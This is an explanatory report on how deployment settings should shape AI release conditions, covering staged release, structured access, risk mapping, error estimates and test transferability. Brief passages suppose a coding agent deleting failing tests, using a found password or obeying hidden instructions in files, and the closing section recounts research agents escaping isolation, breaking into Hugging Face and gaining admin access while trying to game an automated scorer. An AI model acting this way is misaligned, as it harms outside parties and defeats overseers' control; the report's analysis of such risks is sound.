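# How Deployment Context Should Shape Release Conditions and Documentation for AI Models

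## Models, deployments and forms of release

Release conditions are an AI developer's requirements for who may use its model, for what purpose, with which safeguards and under whose supervision. Deployment context covers who uses the system, for what purpose, on whom, with which powers and under whose control. One model can now serve the general public, a hospital, a computer-security team, a government department and the developer's own staff. A condition that suits one of these settings may be pointless or harmful in another. For example, stopping a model from discussing software flaws does not affect a tourist planning a trip, but it removes most of the model's value for a team that repairs such flaws.

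### The model, the system and the people around them

In the strict sense, an AI model is only the trained network. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions and found no consistent line between "model" and "system". They proposed that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) and the architecture that determines how those numbers turn an input into an output. A system, in their proposal, consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that joins these to any other parts. Under these definitions, a company's standing instructions for its chatbot and any database the chatbot consults belong to the system, while parameters added by fine-tuning (further training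 on selected data) belong to the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system. An AI agent, which pursues a goal by using tools, normally counts as a system too because, according to the European Commission, it has an interface. Everyday usage is looser, and companies often use "model" for a network sold together with its filters and instructions.

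Suppose an airline puts a chat assistant on its website to change bookings and refund tickets. An AI company trained the underlying model. A software firm wrote the instructions, connected the model to the booking records, added a filter for abusive language and sold the result to the airline. The AI company is the model provider and the software firm is the system provider. The airline is the deployer under the European Union's AI Act because it uses the system under its own authority (European Commission, *Article 3*). A passenger who types a question is a user. Her brother, who is on the same booking and loses his seat when the assistant cancels it by mistake, is an affected person, even though he never used the assistant. If the airline had built the assistant itself, it would be both system provider and deployer.

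Courts have already had to decide which of these parties is responsible for harm. Sun and colleagues describe the case of AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot app built on another company's language model. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the app's two developers of producing obscene material for profit. The defendants argued that the model was inherently able to produce explicit output and that they had merely exposed this ability. The court focused instead on how they had altered instructions, weakened safety settings and designed the app to draw users towards explicit conversation. An Italian case shows the opposite difficulty, that changes to a system may leave a problem in the model unresolved. In 2023 the data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, partly because of personal data in the training material. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures and user rights to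 the system, but never made clear whether it had removed the data that had shaped the model.

### Three decisions and the conditions on them

"Release" is often used for three separate decisions. Releasing a model means making it available outside the organisation that developed it, either as a file to download or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model on the provider's computers. Granting access means letting a particular person or firm use the model. Deploying means putting a system to work on a task. The AI company might release its model in March, open an account for the software firm in May after checking the firm's identity, and play no part when the airline switches the assistant on in September.

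A company can deploy a new model without releasing it, for example by using it only among its own staff. When a company releases an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the model's parameters, and the company cannot recall them afterwards.

Each of the decisions can come with conditions. The main kinds are listed below, with most examples taken from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022), a chapter on how developers can control the use of their AI systems.

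- Vetting: a developer that wants to keep its language model out of medical diagnosis turns away applicants who plan to use it for that.
- Safeguards: a filter blocks harmful requests before they reach the model, or harmful answers before they reach the user.
- Permitted uses: for GPT-3, its language model of 2020, OpenAI allowed customers to extract keywords from a text, banned spam, and judged the writing of social media posts case by case.
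- Limits: each customer may send only a set number of requests, or the service is closed to minors.
- Monitoring: the provider checks incoming requests and notices that a customer who promised a mathematics tutor is running a chatbot on any subject.
- Contract terms: a licence allows research and forbids commercial use.

### What the provider and the deployer each know

Whoever sets such conditions lacks some of the relevant knowledge. The provider of a general-purpose model knows how it was trained and what it can do in tests, but does not know most of its uses. The AI company in the example has never read the airline's refund rules and does not know how many users are stranded at an airport. The airline knows its rules and its customers' situations but cannot inspect the model.

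The evidence about providers is mostly about disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they make public. Their lowest scores were for the downstream impact of their models, where they averaged 15%. A company may know more about its customers than it publishes, so a low score does not prove that it lacks this information. Developers of open-weight models are more likely to lack it, because they cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. The California report therefore suggests collecting figures from the sites that host such models, which can count downloads and requests.

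Deployers are no better off. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), model providers hold the training data, the means of testing and the bargaining power, and the AI Act requires no more than high-level documentation from them. The Act leaves further gaps to written agreements between the firms, which puts the firm with less bargaining power at a disadvantage. Intermediaries can make matters worse. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a case study of language models in emergencies, points out that sellers of packaged AI software do not necessarily understand how it works, so the airline may ask its supplier a sensible question and get no useful answer.

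More testing before release helps only up to a point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which results in pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use. A provider that runs the model on its own computers can learn more by monitoring how customers use it, though this somewhat reduces their privacy. Even then, a provider that sees a question about a cancelled flight and the model's answer cannot tell whether airline staff checked the answer before the refund went through. The provider shares some of what it knows with customers through model cards and system cards, which describe a model or system and its tests.

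### From staged release to structured access

The practice of attaching such conditions to language models took shape with GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse. OpenAI had trained four versions and published them one at a time: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that larger versions tended to perform better, so the team could study the effects of a weaker version before deciding whether to release the next. During the staged release, four universities and institutes worked with OpenAI on misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written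 text. These partners signed a non-commercial agreement, received a secure interface to the larger versions, or both.

OpenAI found minimal evidence that GPT-2 was misused. Its staff monitored public forums and saw some discussion of spam and phishing, mostly from people with little technical understanding, but no working tools. This gives only limited support for staged release. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that they could not observe governments or skilled criminals. The delay may have held misuse back, but GPT-2 may also have been too poor a tool to be worth misusing. The team noted that getting consistently convincing text from such models still took a lot of human supervision. The delay also did not prevent students outside OpenAI from replicating the model, and one group published its version before OpenAI had finished releasing its own.

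The team learned practical lessons that still apply. Each sharing agreement took a long time to negotiate, so they proposed vetting a partner once for access to several models. They also saw that each additional partner raised the chance of a leak.

Shevlane's objection to the GPT-2 method is more basic. Limiting a model's size is a crude control because a smaller model is worse at everything, including harmless tasks. He classed GPT-2's release as "selective disclosure", which means sharing some information and withholding the rest, and argued that this cannot work well for a technology with both good and bad uses. People either know too little to use it at all or know enough to use it as they please. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users either couldn't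 generate text with it or found substitute code online and had full use of it.

Under structured access, the alternative Shevlane described, a developer lets people use a model without giving them the model file. This requires use controls as well as modification and reproduction controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, through either the software or procedures such as vetting. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the system or building their own copy. Both are far easier to enforce when the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can also change the rules later or withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Shevlane's main early case was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved customers used through an API. The restricted releases of 2026, in which companies opened models to selected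 users, follow the same logic.

One obvious objection to letting developers control access is that it gives a great deal of power to a few companies with something to sell. Shevlane gave two replies. First, governments can regulate access decisions, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors, whereas a free download lets each user do as they like but gives them no say over what others do. Second, wide availability does not by itself spread power. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but the police still make the arrests, and an employee with a copy of workplace surveillance software cannot use it to monitor the boss. The second reply seems right for some technologies but much less so for a general writing or coding tool. The first is a proposal, and Shevlane accepted that the developer decides alone until a government or some other outside body acts on it.

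### Six levels, and what they leave out

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reviewed systems from 2018 to 2022 and set out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, though the developer may announce that the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over a planned period | GPT-2 |
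| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | A connection for other software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The model's weights, without some other components such as training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component, including training data and code | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

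The more open a release is, the more thoroughly outsiders can study and audit the system, but the less control the developer has over misuse. A more closed release gives the developer more control and concentrates power in the companies that hold the models. Solaiman found that after GPT-2 the more powerful language models, especially those of large companies, tended to be more closed.

The six levels are useful shorthand, but they combine different choices about release. "Staged" describes a timetable, and a developer can stage the release of either a hosted or a downloadable model. Solaiman separately considers whether a release is gated, meaning open only to selected people, since hosted, API and downloadable models can each be gated or public. A model also does not always stay at the level its developer chose. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through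 a hosted service before releasing the weights, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) later addressed a larger omission by distinguishing availability (whether a component has been released) from access (whether people can use it in practice). It divided access into resourcing, technical usability and utility.

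Resourcing is chiefly the hardware and money needed to use a model. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but by one estimate from early 2025, running it at its original precision took at least 11 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $300,000 before the cost of servers. A compressed version still needed eight chips, at $200,000. GPT-4's weights were not public, but a small university laboratory could use it more easily because it needed no hardware to run the model and paid $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input.

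Technical usability covers interfaces, APIs and the skill needed to use a model. In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, a talk on the same work, Solaiman (2025) recalled the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025 after working on his plan with ChatGPT. She attributed this to how easy the interface is for people without technical training, not to the model. Utility is whether the available capabilities serve a given group, for instance whether a model handles their language. Adding a less common language makes a model useful to people whom earlier models left out, but also to attackers who speak that language, and the provider often has few staff able to monitor what they write.

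In each category the same change helps both kinds of user, so a provider cannot use the framework to decide whether to make it. The framework does show that the right decision may change over time. Other companies soon offered Llama 3.1 through their own APIs for about $5 per million input tokens, so a laboratory or a fraudster unable to afford the chips could use the model. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, with smaller versions, some of which ran on a personal computer. If a provider publishes weights and relies on cost or difficulty to limit misuse, others can remove that barrier without its consent.

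## Describing a setting and estimating its risks

The choice between these forms of release depends on where people will use the system, so whoever decides needs a written description of the setting. Without one, two people can agree that a system is "fine for hospitals" while one is thinking of a tool that edits letters and the other of a tool that advises patients at night.

### What a description should contain

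A useful description of a setting covers eight features: the users and their skill, the task, the people affected, the system's tools and permissions, the scale of use, how people check the system's work, whether its effects can be reversed, and who can switch it off. The table describes three invented settings using these features, with figures for one month.

| | Public chat app | Hospital reply drafts | Bank's coding agent |
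|---|---|---|---|
| Users and skill | Anyone, mostly without medical training | Nurses and doctors | Software engineers |
| Task | Answer health questions | Draft replies to patients' messages | Write changes to the bank's software |
| Affected people | The person asking, or a relative they ask about | Patients | Account holders and the people they pay |
| Tools and permissions | Web search | Reads patient records, cannot send messages | Edits code and runs tests |
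| Scale | 1,000,000 questions | 10,000 drafts | 2,000 changes |
| Human checking | Whatever the user does | A clinician reads each draft | Engineers review each change, after automatic tests |
| Reversibility | Poor once someone acts on the advice | Good until the clinician sends the reply | Good for code, poor for payments already made |
| Who can switch it off | The provider | The hospital's IT department | The engineer on duty |

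People who never use the system are the easiest to overlook because they do not appear as users in its logs. A father asks the chat app about his daughter's fever, and the daughter bears the consequences of a wrong answer. The bank's customers do not know that an AI agent changed the software that handles their payments. Neither the daughter nor the customers can rephrase the request, notice an odd answer or switch to another tool, so they depend on others to check the system's work.

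In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) say that an outside assessor should consider affected communities as well as leaders, designers, developers, deployers and users. They tried the same assessment on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. A wrong tag probably makes extra work for the company's staff, whereas a wrong allocation can leave a household without help.

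The entry on permissions should record what the system can do, regardless of its instructions. If the coding agent is instructed to wait for approval but its login lets it release code, the entry should say that it can release code. The entry on switching off should name someone who can switch the system off at any hour. A deployer that uses a model through an API can cut its own connection immediately, but it cannot repair the model or stop others from using it.

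### Turning concerns into things to measure

A table like this doesn't show which facts about a setting matter most to the people there. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a method for finding out, called context specification. It turns vague concerns into "constructs", explicit definitions of properties, behaviours or outcomes that an evaluator can observe. The paper's example is an imaginary publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants to use an AI hiring tool. The tool ranks applicants for the safety-critical job of rail operations controller, and recruiters can question a chatbot about each applicant.

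The team first collects information on the system's stakeholders, purpose and foreseeable uses, the organisation's constraints, and the rules that apply. At the rail operator, this information comes from organisation charts, recruitment figures, the vendor's documents and internal memos.

The team next finds out what people care about through interviews, workshops, surveys and document review. A language model can summarise the documents and suggest topics, but it is much less useful for learning about informal workarounds, incentives and time pressure. People seldom write these down, so the team normally has to talk to staff directly. The team then groups the concerns and defines a construct for each. For example, "Is this tool creating rework for my staff, or actually saving time?" is a concern about productivity, and the worry that employees will lean on the tool and lose their skills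 is a concern about over-reliance.

The team also works out how the system's behaviour could lead to each outcome. Holmes and colleagues call this a linking mechanism. Recruiters with hundreds of applications and little time may accept the applicants at the top of the list. They may settle on an opinion of an applicant from the chatbot's summary before they open the application. The ranking may also favour the wrong qualities, such as a tidy career history, when the job is to manage disruption on the railway.

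All this goes into a document called the Context Brief. For the rail operator, it lists the stakeholders, the points at which staff can accept, override or escalate a ranking, the office's constraints and habits, the linking mechanisms, and the open questions. These include how often recruiters override the ranking, in which direction, and whether anyone records the overrides. The brief also shows which questions a team can answer from the model's outputs alone and which require observing people at work. Over-reliance under time pressure has to be observed at work, so benchmark scores can't settle it.

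Describing a setting and estimating its risks should produce a shared definition of success and harm, indicators for later tests, and a record of what remains uncertain. Managers can use these to decide whether to pilot, expand or retire the system.

Holmes and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits. The paper does not test it on a real deployment, and its one example comes from a high-risk public setting. Many organisations lack the skills to run such an exercise, and the internal records it depends on are often incomplete or out of date. Office politics may also limit what people will say. For example, a recruiter may not admit in front of a manager that she accepts every ranking. The method does not produce thresholds, so the operator still has to decide how much over-reliance is too much. The sample brief also has no entry for permissions or for switching the system off. That matters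 little for a tool that only ranks applicants, but someone using the method for the bank's coding agent would have to add both.

### Deciding whether to go ahead

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) connects the description to a decision. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The Map function, set out in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), has five parts:

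- Map 1 establishes the context, including purpose, users, laws, expectations and the organisation's tolerance for risk.
- Map 2 categorises the system by its tasks and records the limits of its knowledge and how people will oversee its output.
- Map 3 compares expected benefits and costs, and defines the scope of use.
- Map 4 covers the risks and benefits of every component, including software and data from other firms.
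- Map 5 estimates the likelihood and size of each effect on individuals, groups and society.

An organisation that has done this should know enough for an initial "go/no-go" decision about whether to build or deploy the system. NIST's accompanying guidance, *Map*, makes it easier to say no by recommending that the organisation consider alternatives without AI and set a maximum level of risk above which it will not deploy. The people who decide should be independent of anyone with money or reputation at stake. If the risks are too difficult to map, that can itself be a reason not to proceed. The guidance also recommends reviewing "off-label" uses, meaning those outside the stated purpose. For instance, the hospital's nurses might start asking the drafting tool to check doses.

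The Map function in NIST's framework is useful for identifying which questions to answer but gives little guidance on how to answer them. Map 5 requires an estimate of likelihood but provides no method for calculating it. NIST also lets organisations choose which parts of the framework to apply, so readers learn little from the claim alone that an organisation followed it. NIST is now revising the 2023 text.

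A sound system can still fail because the organisation that receives it is not ready. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, propose a test of this for public institutions. They look at five conditions, each for a particular system and a particular scale of use:

- Institutional and operational fit: someone has the authority to approve or stop the system, it suits the way staff work, and they have training.
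- Data: the institution can lawfully obtain data that represent the people it serves, and keep them up to date.
- Human oversight: qualified reviewers exist, can overrule the system, and have somewhere to refer the people it flags.
- Money: there is a budget for maintenance after the pilot ends.
- Regulation: the institution has settled consent, privacy, data sharing and how people can contest a result.

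The result is one of four stages of readiness instead of a score: not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, or ready for broader deployment. Some gaps, such as having no legal basis for sharing data, rule out deployment. Others only restrict its scope. For example, an institution with too few trained operators might still be able to run a small pilot.

Legara and colleagues derived the test from two projects in a large public school system. One estimates young pupils' body measurements from photographs to identify children who may need a referral. The team collected data and built an early model within two months, but extending data collection to more schools took more than six additional months because each site had to agree. The system has since reached about a dozen schools. The other analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties.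 Before wider use, internal reviewers set conditions that did not concern the model's accuracy. They required limits on who could see the risk scores, protection against stigmatising labels, consent procedures and a formal route to help.

Both cases show that institutional gaps can hold back a promising system, but because the test was derived from these cases, they do not show that institutions that pass it do better. Legara and colleagues call for independent replication in other sectors and countries, but they also claim that each of the five conditions is necessary, which two cases cannot establish. The question about oversight is still useful for the hospital in the table. If its clinicians have ten seconds for each draft, the entry "a clinician reads each draft" is true but is little evidence of effective oversight.

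### Error, misuse and models that act against their operators

Harm in any of these settings comes mainly from the system making a mistake, a person misusing it, or the model acting against its operators' intentions. Each source depends on different features of the setting.

The harm from errors grows with the scale of use and with the gap between what users know and what the task requires. A nurse who reads a draft recommending ten times the normal dose of a painkiller will probably stop, but a worried parent may not. Human checking and the ability to reverse an action then determine whether a mistake causes an injury.

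The risk of misuse depends on who can use the system, what it can do for them, and how much that adds to what they could already do. NIST advises organisations to expect people to repurpose and misuse widely deployed tools. The chat app is open to strangers, while the main concern at the hospital is that a staff member will use the tool to look through a neighbour's records. At the bank, an outsider might hide instructions in a file that the coding agent will read. Checking by the user is the main protection against errors, but it doesn't help when the user wants the harmful result. Expert users catch more mistakes but can also do more damage on purpose.

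A model can act against its operators' intentions. For example, a coding agent might delete a failing test instead of fixing the fault, or use a password it found to get around a restriction. The risk from such behavior depends most on the model's permissions. It also depends on how long the system works unobserved, whether it can alter its own logs, and how quickly someone can stop it and undo what it did. The number of users matters much less, because one agent with access to a payment system could do more damage than a million conversations with a chatbot that has no tools. Review is less dependable than it is for honest mistakes, because the model may produce work that looks right to the reviewer.

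Conditions aimed at one source of risk may therefore do nothing about another. Checking the identity of the bank's engineers does not restrain the agent, and removing web search from the chat app may make its medical advice worse.

### Estimating how many errors reach people

For ordinary errors, a simple formula gives a first estimate:

errors reaching people = uses × error rate × share of errors not caught

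Suppose that the system in each of the three settings makes an error in 1% of uses.

| Setting | Uses | Errors at 1% | Share not caught | Errors reaching people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat app | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 |
| Hospital reply drafts | 10,000 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Bank's coding agent | 2,000 | 20 | 5% | 1 |

At the same error rate, 9,000 times as many errors go uncaught in the chat app as at the bank. If the bank's reviewers get tired and miss 20% of errors instead of 5%, the number reaching customers rises from one to four. The chat app's users already miss most errors, so if they caught none, the number would rise only from 9,000 to 10,000. A better model or a narrower range of permitted questions would do more for the app, while the bank should first protect the quality of its reviews.

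The share of errors not caught is usually the hardest number to find. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people online, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 51 (81%) had not cross-checked what they read, which makes the assumed 90% plausible for the chat app, though perhaps a little high. Only 30 of the 63 followed the advice, and advice does no direct harm unless someone follows it. The sample is small, and cross-checking is not the same as catching an error. A hospital or bank can measure its own figure by planting known errors in a sample of drafts or code changes and counting how many the reviewers find.

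The count then needs weighting by severity. The bank's one error would do as much harm as the app's 9,000 if it were 9,000 times as severe as the app's average error, which is quite possible. If a typical wrong answer in the app sends someone on a needless £10 trip to the pharmacy, all 9,000 cost £90,000. A faulty code change that pays thousands of bills twice could easily cost more. The bank's one error a month is also only an average. If its errors are independent, there is about a 37% chance that none gets through in a given month, so several months without an error are poor evidence that the agent is safe.

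An average severity can also hide rare but serious errors. Most of the app's errors may be trivial, but a few may tell people with heart attacks to stay at home. It is better to estimate how often each type of error occurs, multiply by its severity and add up the results. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that, in one test condition, GPT-5.4 chose the right level of urgency in only 42.9% of 112 cases but recognised all 28 emergencies. Its mistakes tended to overstate the urgency. Such a system would waste patients' time and fill waiting rooms, but it would be much safer than one that scored 90% and missed some of the emergencies.

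### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives only an average, so it does not show whether errors are spread out or clustered. If the hospital's model misreads the units for one drug, it will repeat the mistake in every draft about that drug, and a clinician who finds the first draft convincing will probably accept the rest. An average of 20 errors a month could then mean no errors for nine months and 200 in the tenth.

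Failures can also be correlated between organisations. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that when many firms build on one model, its biases can repeat across sectors. The same person might be denied a job, a college place and a flat because of the same bias. No organisation would notice the pattern because each would see only its own error.

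A total also doesn't show who bears the harm. Suppose one tenth of the chat app's questions come from people who write in a dialect the model handles badly. If its error rate is 5.5% for them and 0.5% for everyone else, the overall rate is still 1%, but their questions account for 55% of the errors.

The formula is least suitable for deliberate harm. If a safeguard fails in 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and can then repeat whatever worked. A model that acts against its operators' intentions may choose a time or method that reviewers are likely to miss. In both cases, multiplying an average error rate by an average detection rate makes little sense.

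### Why test results may not carry over

The formula also needs an error rate that is accurate for the setting, but deployers often borrow one from a test done elsewhere. This is risky because a model's accuracy can differ between settings. For example, in 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to US hospitals, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers then measured its AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests found values from 0.47 to 0.83. One suspected cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, although a doctor who orders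 antibiotics may already suspect an infection.

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals could tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. It beat the old version at every site, but its AUROC still ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare could set it at 37. Michigan would have missed more patients with sepsis if it had copied Emory's threshold.

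The burden of false alarms also varied. At the 60% setting, 13% of the encounters the model flagged at Michigan involved sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC of the four, but only 20% of its flagged encounters involved sepsis, because the condition was rarer there. Wong and colleagues recommend that each institution validate the model locally and find ways to limit repeated alerts.

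Results can change even more with the person using the system. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports a randomised Oxford study of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

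Given the full scenarios without a human user, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at identifying conditions.

The transcripts help explain the gap. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. In one extreme case, two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark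 room.

Neither of two cheaper tests predicted these failures. On multiple-choice questions from medical exams, models sometimes scored above 80% on topics where their human users scored below 20%. In the second test, a language model played the patient in place of the human participants. These simulated patients did better than real people. Their results for each scenario only weakly predicted how well real people chose an action, and did not predict how well they named conditions.

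The study is limited because its participants were acting out a scenario and were not ill themselves, and because its models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but leave open whether their users will benefit. The study found that a model's score alone cannot stand in for the score of people using it, and this finding should last.

Results can be very different with more knowledgeable users. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model reached the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The cases and tasks differed from those at Oxford, so training is not the only possible explanation. Still, a provider that tested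 with only one of these groups might have withheld a tool that helps students a great deal, or offered the public a tool that did not help them.

The format of a test also affects its results, including for newer models. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, a health chatbot for consumers, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of this came from the test, which forced the chatbot to answer with one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. For an asthma attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 trials when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 went from 4 of 25 to all 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

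That suggests the original test was too harsh, but when the team ran six models on the 60 original cases in a second experiment, free answers to messages in a patient's style scored slightly lower than answers in the exam format (78.7% against 81.8%). The 51.6% figure rested on variants of four cases. On the basic versions of these, the six models underestimated the urgency in 17% of exam-style answers and 50% of free ones. All of the free answers that counted as failures had recommended care the same day, which the scoring treated as one level too low. Many other free answers made their advice depend on something the patient should check first, which a chatbot can follow up on in a real conversation but not in a test with a single message. Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that an error rate can be too high or too low if the test does not resemble the use, but they did not test ChatGPT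 Health itself, so they have not shown that it is safe.

Replacing an old model with a new one does not solve this problem. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each. The best model was right 74% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. Later models may well score higher, but a deployer should test them on its own task rather than assume they do. NIST likewise calls for evidence of performance under conditions similar to deployment. That means testing the chat app with members of the public who type their own messages, and testing the hospital's drafts with clinicians who read at their usual speed.

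### Fairness depends on the use

Unequal burdens are especially hard to judge before anyone knows the setting. Raman and colleagues distinguish three levels at which unfairness can arise. At the model level, speech recognition makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. At the system level, the effect depends on how people use the transcript. Mistakes are a nuisance in a private voice memo but could affect a judgment in a court record. At the societal level, many such decisions together can widen existing gaps in health, wealth or access to justice.

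Removing the bias before release can backfire. Raman and colleagues give the example of a model altered so that it never produces racist language, which may be unable to find the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying a home. Researchers also do not yet understand well how a provider's choices in training affect fairness in later uses.

Raman and colleagues therefore propose requiring providers and deployers to gather and share information, rather than to meet a fixed standard for fair results. Providers would study how their training decisions affect different groups and disclose which deployers use their models, so that outsiders can trace a harm to its source. Deployers would disclose what they use the system for, how it adapts to individual users and which groups those users belong to. They would also test the system before and after launch. Raman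 and colleagues concede that disclosure does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. Disclosure also leaves the hardest decision, how large a difference between groups is acceptable in a given use, to the deployer or a regulator.

One common test is to keep everything about a case the same except the person's group. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) gave three models the same headache, blurred vision and nausea to assess, but varied the patient's demographic details, including gender. The researchers ran each version 30 times per model to allow for random variation. They chose cheaper models, such as GPT-5.4-mini, because companies are more likely to build these into symptom checkers than flagship ones. A hospital can use the same method with its own messages and the exact model it plans to use.

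Such tests cover only part of the problem. Raman and colleagues note that swapping a demographic label can give misleading results if it ignores how people's lives differ. Two patients with the same illness may describe it in different words, or write to the hospital at different stages. To find such differences, the hospital has to compare results for real patients and know which groups they belong to. Some people, such as non-citizens, may have good reason not to reveal that. Raman and colleagues suggest collecting only the attributes the analysis needs and keeping collection, access and analysis separate.

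## Choosing internal use, hosted access or downloadable weights

After describing the settings and estimating their risks, a provider decides whether to keep a model in-house, serve it from computers the provider controls, or publish the weights. This decision comes before the choice of filters, vetting and contract terms because it determines which of them the provider can enforce. For example, a provider can close the account of a hospital that misuses a hosted model, but can only complain or sue if the hospital has downloaded the model. Solaiman distinguishes six levels of release, but the three forms in the table differ most in what a provider can still do afterwards.

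| | Internal use | Hosted access | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider can see | All activity, if it keeps logs and checks them | Requests and answers, but little of what follows | Download counts and public reports |
| What it can change | Model, safeguards and permissions | Model and safeguards, at the risk of breaking customers' products | Future versions only |
| What it can withdraw | The whole model | One account, one capability or the whole model | Its own copy and its support |
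| Who bears the risk | Staff, the company, and outsiders its systems can reach | Users and the people their work affects | Potentially anyone |
| How it typically fails | Weaker safeguards than customers get | Misuse that resembles ordinary work, or theft of the weights | Someone removes the safeguards |

A company might use a model internally in January, offer it through an API in March and publish the weights in November. It can later withdraw API access, but it can't undo the release of the weights.

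### Internal use

A model used only inside the company that built it is still deployed. Staff act on its answers, and its agents write code, run experiments and help train later models. Faults in the model can therefore spread into the company's systems and later models. Any route from those systems to the internet also exposes outsiders to these faults, though they have not agreed to this and may not know that the model exists.

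OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this happened in July 2026. The company was testing how well several models could break into software, and it ran them with fewer safeguards than its customers get so that it could measure their full ability. Most of the trouble came from a research model it never meant to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they exploited flaws in a shared internal service to get online and exchange messages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

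Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could pass tasks they could not solve. The counts are approximate because the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

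Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, and no customer had access to the research model. Withholding the model from release therefore did not prevent the harm, but ordinary safeguards might have. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The company also had monitors that check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though that estimate benefits from hindsight.

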